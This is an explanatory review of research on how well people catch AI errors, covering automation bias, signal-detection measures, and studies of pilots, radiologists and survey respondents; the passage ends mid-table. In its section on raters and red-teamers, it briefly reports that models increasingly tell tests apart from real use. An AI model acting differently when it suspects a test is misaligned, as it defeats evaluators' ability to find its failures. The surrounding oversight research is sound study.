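# Expertise and catching AI errors: do people in the middle over-trust AI most, and who should be chosen to check it?

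## What it means to catch an AI error, and what counts as expertise

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's output and correct or stop the system when it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hospital setting, in which a tool analyses a head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and computes a probability of bleeding. Suppose the probability is low and the tool highlights nothing. The tool may be wrong, and the radiologist, who can see the same scan, must decide whether to accept its answer. Researchers disagree about how much the radiologist's expertise helps with this decision, and some think a little expertise can make the decision worse.

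The case can end in four ways. The names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged used-car listings with AI advice.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker follows the advice** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence: the error gets through |
| **Checker rejects the advice** | Detrimental override: a false alarm | Corrective override: the checker catches the error |

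Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, which leads to repeated detrimental adherence. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice when following it would have been better, an error known as detrimental override.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders treatment because the tool flagged a bleed that isn't there. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks a real bleed. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt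 at six of the 100 events, and people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for people without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and people followed an average of 3.92 of them. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84, so removing the aid would have eliminated the automation bias but lowered overall performance.

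### Why changing one's answer is not the same as over-trust

Many experiments record how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of over-trust on its own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read scans before seeing the tool's answer, and each disagrees with the tool on ten of them. The only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", so either the reader or the tool is right each time. The tool is right on five of the ten. Ana and Ben both switch to the tool's answer five times, a switching rate of 50%. But Ana switches on the five scans where the tool is right and gets all ten right, while Ben switches on the five where it is wrong and gets none right. Chloe has a better tool, which is right on nine of her ten disagreements. She switches every time, which looks gullible, but she gets nine right.

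In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise argue that neither the rate of switching nor the rate of agreement with the AI shows whether reliance was appropriate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out that a person who agrees with the AI may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer alone.

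The fix is to record the person's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures built from these records. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they started out right and the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which they switched to the advice, out of those where they started out wrong and the advice was right. Ana scores 5 out of 5 on both measures, and Ben scores 0 out of 5 on both. Chloe scores 9 out of 9 on AI reliance but 0 out of 1 on self-reliance, which reveals her weakness, though one case is hardly enough to judge her by.

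This matters because Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used switching as the outcome in the nine-country experiment that found a peak among people in the middle.

### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean at least three things here. Task skill is how well a person does the job without AI. AI knowledge is what the person knows about how AI systems work and fail, whatever the job. Tool experience is how long the person has worked with the system under review.

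Task skill, knowledge of AI and experience with a particular tool often don't occur in the same person. A radiologist with twenty years of practice may be very good at reading scans but have no idea how a neural network fails. The engineer who trained the tool knows a lot about AI but could not find a bleed unaided. A junior doctor who has used the tool daily for two years may have learned that it makes mistakes on scans from one particular machine, without knowing why.

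Experience with a tool can also teach people to watch it less closely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016. It drove so smoothly that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A long run without visible failures gives users experience with the tool but little practice at catching its errors.

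Some researchers distinguish domain knowledge from knowledge of AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* asked people separately about their familiarity with judging used-car prices and with AI, although both answers were self-ratings. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, also list AI literacy and professional expertise as separate influences. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), domain knowledge and AI literacy might compensate for, reinforce or weaken each other, but few studies have examined how they interact. The research also includes few experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

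### Deciding to check, noticing, acting

Catching an error takes three steps, and a person can fail at any of them.

To catch an error, a checker first has to decide to look. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that some people said they checked when a result seemed "suspicious". That works for clumsy errors, but it misses errors that look fine because they don't prompt a check.

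The checker then has to notice the fault, and can miss it even with the right information open. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription, and a built-in drug reference held the information needed to spot it. In some scenarios the software gave correct alerts. In others it missed the danger and warned about a harmless drug instead, and in a control condition it gave no alerts. Fewer students checked the relevant reference when the alerts were wrong than when there were none. But many who did check it still made errors. With the faulty alerts, 46% missed the dangerous prescription despite having opened the right page, compared with 35% without any alerts. Of those who read the page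 contradicting a false warning, 45.9% followed the warning anyway.

Last, the checker has to act. Gaube and colleagues list authority, relevant skill, willingness and the availability of a useful intervention among the conditions for intervening. A junior doctor may see the bleed but lack the standing to overrule the tool, or may have a quota of scans to finish by noon. In an experiment, this doctor looks the same as one who missed the bleed, because both accept the wrong answer.

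The three kinds of expertise probably help at different steps. Task skill should matter most for noticing errors, because someone who cannot read a scan gains nothing by looking at it longer. AI knowledge may help in deciding which outputs to check. Telling people to check seems to help little. In a second experiment by Skitka, telling people they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce commission errors. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the usual training to 2.59, but omission errors did not change.

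### Measuring how well someone catches errors

To measure how well someone checks AI outputs, an experimenter needs outputs already known to be correct or wrong. One way to get them is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among correct outputs. The experimenter then measures the catch rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of correct outputs that the checker marks as wrong.

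Neither is enough alone, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to human oversight, combines them into two other quantities:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies. The point is measured in standard deviations from the average, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

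One way to model error-checking is to assume that each output gives the checker a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. The strengths of these impressions form two bell curves, one for wrong outputs and another, usually lower on the scale, for correct outputs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity (d′) as the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the checker cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion (c) is how strong the impression must be before the checker objects, measured from halfway between the curves, so a checker with a higher c objects less often.

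Say Dana checks 200 outputs, 100 of which contain seeded errors. She flags 80 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the correct ones as errors. Then z(H) = z(80%) = 0.84 and z(F) = z(20%) = −0.84, so d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. Two colleagues check the same set.

| Checker | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Eli | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Fay | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |

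Fay has the same catch rate as Dana but no ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Eli has a much lower catch rate than Dana, but he tells wrong from right almost as well and wants more evidence before he objects. Whether a hospital should prefer Dana or Eli depends on how common errors are and how serious they are. In 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, Dana would catch 16 and wrongly object to 196 good outputs, while Eli would catch 10 and wrongly object to 49. It may be possible to persuade Eli to object more readily, but Fay needs to learn the job.

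Expertise might improve people's sensitivity without changing their criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people, most of them with some form of AI help, judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. People with more task knowledge were better at telling whether a theme was present (sensitivity), but the amount of evidence they required before accepting one (criterion) was no different. AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required, with no significant change in overall accuracy, and knowledgeable people seemed as susceptible to this effect as anyone else. The participants were lay people, and a "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not an AI error, so the result is suggestive at best for error-catching.

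The sign of c can differ between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a positive c means a readiness to reject AI advice, the reverse of its meaning here. The paper also finds that a criterion that leans towards accepting advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt it when the person is more accurate.

### Raters, red-teamers and overseers

People check AI outputs during training as well as at work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two or more answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers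 score highly. If raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to score fluent wrong answers highly, and training produces more of them. The choice of raters is therefore a safety question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to refinement after initial training, which includes RLHF.

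Red-teamers search for a model's failures, often before release, by trying requests and situations that might trigger them. They have to guess where the failures are, because nobody gives them a suspect answer to accept or reject. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes that guessing harder. Overseers are responsible for accepting, correcting or stopping what a system does once it is running. Gaube and colleagues count as oversight both a radiologist overriding one output and a developer watching for a decline across thousands. When the work is too long or difficult for a person to judge reliably, developers use methods called scalable oversight to help people judge it. For instance, another model may criticise the answer, though somebody still has to decide whether the criticism is sound.

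### Why the shape of the curve matters

If over-trust falls steadily as expertise rises, an employer can simply hire the most qualified applicant and train people as much as the budget allows. Each gain in expertise would reduce over-trust at least a little.

The alternative is a non-monotonic curve, in which over-trust rises and then falls as expertise grows. In an invented example, novices catch 60 of 100 errors because they distrust the machine, people with a little knowledge catch 45 because they think they understand it, and experts catch 75. A one-day course that moved novices into the middle group would then lead them to catch 15 fewer errors per hundred, and their certificates would make the loss hard to suspect. Hiring a slightly better-qualified applicant could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems, but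 they also warn that slight familiarity with a technology can breed overconfidence. If both points are right, a standard set too low could admit mostly the overconfident people it was meant to exclude.

It also matters whether the curve describes knowledge of AI or skill at the task. A short course on AI doesn't change how well a radiologist spots a bleed. Over-trust could peak at moderate AI knowledge and still fall steadily as task skill rises. If so, a hospital that needs a checker would do well to test applicants on reading scans before testing their knowledge of AI.

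## The view that a little knowledge is the most dangerous amount

Some researchers think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to accept its mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's account, people with no background in AI tend to be wary of it and stick to their own judgment. People with a little background feel that they understand AI before they have learned where it fails, so they trust it too much. People with a lot of background know what it does well and when to question it, and they rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call good calibration.

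Horowitz and Kahn call their theory a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, which is slightly confusing because that name usually refers to the finding that the people who are worst at a task overrate themselves. Their theory draws more on a later idea called the "beginner's bubble", which holds that complete novices know how little they know and become overconfident only after some early experience.

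### The nine-country experiment

To test the theory, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. Earlier experiments on automation bias were mostly small and American, so this one was unusually broad. Horowitz and Kahn also registered their predictions in advance.

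Each person used a set of features to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and then five harder. In these they had only 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid some or all of the aircraft's features.

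In most test rounds, people gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and chose whether to change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The remaining rounds had no recommendation, and the first answer stood.

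In rounds with advice, people switched 23% of the time. They switched most often when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, people switched more often for the AI than for the human.

The measure of AI background was an index with three parts:

- Knowledge, which counted for one fifth, was a person's score on two quiz questions about AI.
- Familiarity, which counted for two fifths, was how much the person had heard or read about AI, for instance from friends or in the news.
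- Experience, also two fifths, covered programming experience and whether the person had used a particular application and thought of it as AI.

Knowledge got the smallest weight because the quiz was very hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions fully correctly. Someone could therefore score highly on the index by programming, using AI and following AI news, even if they couldn't answer either question. A high score probably indicates an interested amateur more often than an AI engineer.

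Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how likely people at each level of background were to switch in the rounds with AI advice, controlling for factors such as age, education and the difficulty of the round.

| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | Peak | Switching at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
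| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall. The familiarity curve has the highest peak, but it fits the theory less well than the other three because the people most familiar with AI still switched a little more than the people least familiar with it. However, a person can be very familiar with AI from the news without learning much about how it fails.

Horowitz and Kahn's equation predicts the log-odds of switching, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person switches. If x is the score on the background index, background contributes 1.289x − 1.547x² to the log-odds. Because of the squared term, switching rises with x until x = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and then falls. The raw averages, with nothing held constant, peak much earlier, near the average score of about 0.22. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the equation's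 peak falls at someone who has had more to do with AI than most people, while the raw averages peak at an ordinary member of the public. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring from the middle would need to know which peak to use.

Switching alone can't show whether the people in the middle trusted the AI too much, but one result in the paper's appendix measures how good people's choices were. It covers people who scored below 60% in the practice rounds, and counts only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About 50% of these switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Switching blindly would probably have given a figure near 50%, since half of the advice was wrong and these people were not good at the task themselves. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people with a lot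 of background choose more wisely when to follow the AI, as the theory predicts, but few respondents had that much background.

The better people did in the practice rounds, the less often they switched on the AI's advice. The rate fell steadily from more than 25% for people who got none of the five right to 18% for those who got all five right. But advice from a well-trained human analyst led people to switch about 24% of the time, however well they had done in practice.

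The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, and guessing between two answers would average 2.5. Much of the difference between a good score and a bad one was therefore probably luck, so the effect is hard to attribute to task skill. Horowitz and Kahn treat the score as a measure of self-confidence, which makes more sense because everyone had just seen their own results.

This complicates the theory, because confidence in their own ability to recognize aircraft made people less likely to follow the AI, whereas confidence in their understanding of AI is supposed to make them more likely to. Most of the supporting research is about people's confidence in their own judgments, so it supports the theory partly by analogy. The analogy is closest for people who have to judge whether an AI's answer is sound, because they may stop checking too early if they are overconfident.

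### When confidence outruns skill

The idea of the beginner's bubble comes from *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), which reports six studies. In four of them, people learned from experience to make judgments using several imperfect clues; for example, they diagnosed invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. They did not start out overconfident, but after just a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attribute this to theories, many of them wrong, that people eagerly formed from very little evidence. Later cases challenged those theories, and confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, before confidence began to rise again.

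The other two studies looked for the same pattern over people's lives. Self-rated financial literacy rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older people and rose again late in life, while actual financial knowledge increased slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

This could happen to someone learning to use a chatbot. They ask it twenty questions, catch two mistakes, notice that both involve dates, and conclude that only dates need checking. They have learned something true about the chatbot, but they now check less than they did on the first day. The second rise in confidence fits Horowitz and Kahn's account less well, because it suggests that long experience doesn't always lead to good calibration.

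Sanchez and Dunning followed beginners as they learned. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, instead decided at random who would get a little information, which makes it easier to tell whether the information caused the overconfidence. They asked 86 undergraduates to diagnose written medical cases by choosing among four illnesses. One group got no help, a second studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. The symptoms of each case came in three instalments, and after each one the students chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 25% to 100%.

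Hong and colleagues measured overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy. After the last instalment, the gap was 37 percentage points in the five-minute group, compared with 23 in the group without help and 3 in the group that kept the sheet. The five-minute group was also about nine points less accurate than each of the other groups over the whole experiment. The five minutes of reading apparently made these students worse at diagnosis and more confident.

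In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed new cases but could choose whether to see more symptoms. After the first instalment, the five-minute group asked for more in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in both other groups. After the second, it asked for more in 33%, compared with 45% for students without help and 61% for students with the sheet. The five-minute group was again the most overconfident, although this time it was no less accurate than the others.

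The drop in requests for information is probably the most worrying result for anyone checking AI outputs, because a little knowledge made people less inclined to look. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of a lot of knowledge, because the students who kept the sheet could look up the answers as they went along, which is not the same as being an expert. In an older study that Hong and colleagues describe, Oskamp gave practising clinicians information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose a lot with each stage while their accuracy improved only modestly, so professionals can become overconfident too.

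Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, looked for the pattern in whole populations, using four large surveys from Europe and the United States that spanned 30 years. They counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a sign of overconfidence, since the person could have answered "don't know", and didn't ask people how confident they were. Overconfidence on this measure peaked at intermediate levels of scientific knowledge.

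An earlier version of the research, *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), gives more detail on the European data, which came from more than 80,000 interviews in 34 countries. The interviews included 13 true-or-false questions about science. If people answered only when they knew, nobody would get anything wrong, and each extra correct answer would replace one "don't know". People with the fewest correct answers came close to this pattern, because they mostly answered "don't know". Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores.

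Part of this hump may come from the scoring. Someone who knows none of the answers but guesses every time will get about half of the true-or-false questions right, and so will look like a person with middling knowledge and a lot of misplaced confidence. Someone equally ignorant who admits it will score zero. A person who gets 12 of the 13 questions right has room for only one wrong answer. In the surveys, many people with middling scores do claim to know things that they don't, but some of them may know very little. The researchers warn that the measure might not work for other subjects and that the study does not show cause and effect, according to a press release from LIP, a Portuguese physics laboratory involved in the study.

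### Pilots' flying hours and doctors' memories

Supporters of this view often point to flying as a case where overconfidence leads to accidents. In 2001 Paul Craig, a flight instructor, called the range from about 50 to 350 flying hours "the killing zone" because he found that fatal accidents among private pilots were most frequent there. Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, summarises Craig's explanation: these pilots feel they have mastered the aircraft, but have little experience of rare and difficult events.

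Craig had counted accidents, but Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, pointed out that far more pilots have a few hundred hours than several thousand. The lower range would therefore contain more accidents even if every pilot faced the same risk. The number of accident-free pilots falls with experience in much the same way as the number of accidents, and it alone explains about 71% of the variation in accident counts.

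Knecht therefore divided the pilots into bands of 100 flying hours and calculated the share in each band who had a serious or fatal accident. Of the 67,687 pilots in the records, 1,868 had had such an accident. The accident rates still formed a hump, but it was later and wider than Craig's. Knecht's fitted curves peak at roughly 500 hours for pilots without an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud, and at roughly 830 hours for pilots with one. Risk may also stay fairly high beyond 2,000 hours, a total that someone flying 100 hours a year would take 20 years to reach. If overconfidence is the cause, it can last well past the beginner stage.

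These estimates are uncertain. Few pilots have very high totals, so Knecht has little confidence in the high end of the curve. The calculation also assumes that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year, which Knecht acknowledges is false for any given pilot, so part of the hump could come from pilots in the middle flying more each year. Nobody in this research measured how confident the pilots were.

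Beginners can also have a good record because somebody is watching them. In *The Killing Zone*, Craig (2026) counts 661 accidents among student pilots flying alone from 2012 to 2021. Of these, 41 (6.2%) were fatal, compared with 14.3% of private pilots' accidents. Craig gives the usual explanation, that a flight instructor has to approve a student's solo flights. Knecht left students out, so instructor supervision cannot explain the rise in risk among newly licensed pilots. But the point still applies to AI. If a manager rereads everything a new employee approves, the employee's clean record doesn't show that they were suitably wary of the AI.

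Medicine's well-known "intermediate effect" also peaks among people with a middling level of expertise, but it concerns memory. In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) gave 120 people a 270-word description of a patient with a heart infection. The participants were first-year students in other health subjects, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists (specialists in internal medicine). They had 3.5 minutes, 1.25 minutes or 30 seconds to read the description, then wrote down everything they could remember and gave a diagnosis.

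With 3.5 minutes to read, the medical students recalled more than the beginners or the internists. With 30 seconds, the students lost their advantage over the internists, and the sixth-year students and internists recalled the most. Schmidt and Boshuizen think experts compress what they read. A student remembers a fever, shaking chills and sweating as separate facts, while an internist remembers that the patient has a "septic condition". Building the detailed picture takes time, so students lose their advantage when they have to hurry.

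Diagnostic accuracy rose steadily with training, so the students who remembered more than the internists were still worse at diagnosis. Students' advantage in recall does not appear reliably either. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) ran a similar study with four cases and found that recall rose steadily with expertise. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find the effect in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than both younger students and experts, but diagnoses again became more accurate with experience.

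The medical studies are therefore poor evidence that people in the middle miss more errors. If anything, the diagnoses support the rival view that skill brings steady improvement. The studies do show that one measure can rise and then fall while people keep getting better at the task, and the number of errors a checker catches could change in a similar way.

### How a checker can improve and still catch fewer errors

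Suppose three people look for mistakes in the same 200 AI-written answers, 100 of which contain planted errors. Gita is new to AI and distrusts it. Hugo has used it for a few months and has read a bit about how it works. Ines has spent years studying how AI systems fail.

| Checker | Catch rate (H) | False alarm rate (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita (novice) | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
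| Hugo (middle) | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Ines (expert) | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Sensitivity rises from each person to the next, so Hugo is better than Gita at telling wrong answers from right ones. But he catches 10 fewer errors than she does, because his trust in the AI has grown faster than his skill and he now wants much stronger evidence before he objects.

Together, the formulas for d′ and c give z(H) = d′/2 − c, so the catch rate falls whenever c rises by more than half as much as d′. Hugo's d′ is 0.55 higher than Gita's, so his c could be up to about 0.27 higher without his catch rate falling below hers. It is 0.53 higher. If he had kept Gita's criterion of 0.42, he would have caught 61 errors and wrongly objected to 13 good answers. He knows enough to catch comfortably more errors than Gita, and misses more only because he objects too rarely.

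The example also produces a hump like Horowitz and Kahn's. Half of the answers are wrong, as half of the advice was in their experiment. Gita accepts 65% of all the answers, Hugo 77.5% and Ines 60%. These figures aren't comparable in size with the switching rates, but they fall in the same order, with the person in the middle accepting the most and the expert slightly less than the novice.

Real people resemble Hugo if early learning increases their trust faster than their skill. Some evidence suggests that it does. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more AI background tended to trust AI more, and the five-minute group in Hong's experiment became more confident without becoming more accurate. But Benk and Miller's participants with more task knowledge had greater sensitivity and about the same criterion as everyone else. If AI knowledge works the same way, people like Hugo should catch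 more errors than people like Gita. A direct test would need to measure both sensitivity and the criterion in people checking AI outputs at different levels of AI knowledge, and none of the studies behind this view did that.

Even if Hugo is typical, he is not always the worst person to employ. Suppose each of the three checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Gita misses 50 errors and wrongly objects to 180 good answers. Hugo misses 60 errors but wrongly objects to only 45 good answers, so he makes less than half as many mistakes in total. Ines misses 30 and wrongly objects to 90. Hugo misses 10 more errors than Gita but raises 135 fewer false alarms, so he does more harm than she does only if a missed error is more than 13.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could easily be true of brain scans, but probably not of draft replies to customers. If the AI improved so that only 20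 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the checkers' error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be more than 73.5 times as harmful.

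## The view that skill in the task steadily improves error-catching

The peak in over-trust that Horowitz and Kahn found relates to how much people know about AI. Studies of doctors usually compare them by experience in the job itself, and many find that wrong suggestions do less damage the more experienced the doctor is. If that is right, the person who is best at the task is the best checker, and employers don't need to worry that people with intermediate skill will over-trust AI most.

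### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

One explanation comes from research on factory control. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurization plant in which faults sometimes occurred. They could work it by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. These ratings, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. In another of Lee's experiments, people checked on automation more often when they distrusted it.

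Lee did this work under the psychologist Neville Moray. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises Lee and Moray's conclusion that people who trust a machine more than their own judgment tend to go along with it. A radiologist who gets better at reading scans, and knows it, should therefore defer to the same tool less and less.

But the rule is about confidence, so it predicts that skill will improve error-catching only if confidence rises with skill. An overconfident beginner would also resist the AI's advice. And the rule predicts only that confident people will reject more advice, which doesn't help if they reject good advice along with bad.

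The theory of technology dominance deals with the second problem. Arnold and Sutton proposed it in 1998, after large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, explain that a novice doesn't know enough to judge whether the system's answer is reasonable. The novice may also misread the facts of the case and give the system bad information. An expert can interpret the facts and judge the answer, and can treat the system more like a colleague whose opinion is worth hearing.

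The theory predicts that people rely on a system less as their experience rises from low to moderate. Beyond that, they may rely on it more if the task is complex, they know the system well and it works through problems much as they would. The common summary "experts rely less" is therefore only partly accurate. The risk of a bad decision should fall at every stage as experience rises, at least when the system has more expertise than its user.

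Sutton and colleagues describe several studies that fit this view. In tax work, certain prompts from a system led novices into harmful decisions, while more experienced people considered the prompts without overreacting. In insolvency work, a system's advice made novices more biased and experts less biased. In a medical study, doctors sometimes dropped their own diagnosis when the system didn't list it. They dropped a correct diagnosis in 5.2% of all cases, but the more experienced doctors did this less. The link that Horowitz and Kahn found between good practice scores and less switching also supports this view, but only weakly.

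In this theory, catching errors depends on the checker's current skill, which can fade. Sutton and colleagues expect experts who leave the work to a system for long periods to lose their skill and become as easy to mislead as novices. They cite a company that dropped its tax-planning software after a few years and found that the staff who used to do the task could no longer do it.

### Experiments with at least three levels of experience

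A comparison of novices with experts can't reveal a peak in the middle, because it has no middle. Three medical experiments did include one.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a suggested grade and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

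| Experience | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Bias towards grades that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have identified the good checkers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by five percentage points from the least experienced group to the middle group, and by another 21 points from the middle group to the most experienced. Bias, measured on wrong suggestions that were higher than the true grade, also fell with experience, with slightly more of the improvement between the least experienced group and the middle group. The middle group did not do worst on either measure.

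But the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still graded more than half of these mammograms wrongly. Dratsch found this surprising, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have got wrong anyway.

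Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and kill. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it. The tool itself had raised false alarms on ten of the scans, often over a harmless loop in a blood vessel. Three readers were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

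Without the tool, the groups judged the harmless spots almost identically. The residents rated them "certainly not" an aneurysm 63.3% of the time, the radiologists 60.0% and the neuroradiologists 63.3%. When the tool falsely flagged the spots, the residents' figure fell to 23.3% and the radiologists' to 46.7%, while the neuroradiologists' stayed at 63.3%. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of their 30 readings of these spots, up from nine without the tool. The other two groups' recommendations hardly changed.

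The groups started at the same level, so the difference lies in how they responded to the AI. This makes it a cleaner test than the mammography experiment. The ratings slightly exaggerate the harm, because a resident who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" was less sure but still right.

The tool also helped the residents a lot. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the other groups found nearly all of them either way. With 12 aneurysms and three residents, that means about 11 more aneurysms found, alongside 12 extra MRI recommendations for harmless spots. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off. It would be worse in ordinary practice, where only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so false alarms would make up far more of what the tool flags. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) similarly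 concludes from other studies that correct alerts help junior doctors most and wrong ones can harm them most.

The largest of the three experiments was a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In it, 259 medical students and primary care doctors looked at 21 pictures of eardrums and classified each as normal or as one of two kinds of middle-ear disease. They did this first alone, and then again with an invented AI that was right on 18 pictures and wrong on three.

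Hedman and colleagues measured how far the AI misled people by taking the cases in which someone was right at first and the AI was wrong. The published totals fit a simple ratio of the times people switched to a wrong answer (174) to the times they kept the right one (148), which is about 1.2. The measure comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and is based on the idea of technology dominance. A second ratio covers the cases in which someone was wrong at first and the AI was right. The last two columns below convert the two ratios into approximate percentages, the relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance introduced earlier.

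| Group | Right on the three pictures, alone | Right after the wrong advice | Misleading ratio | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 42% | 48% |
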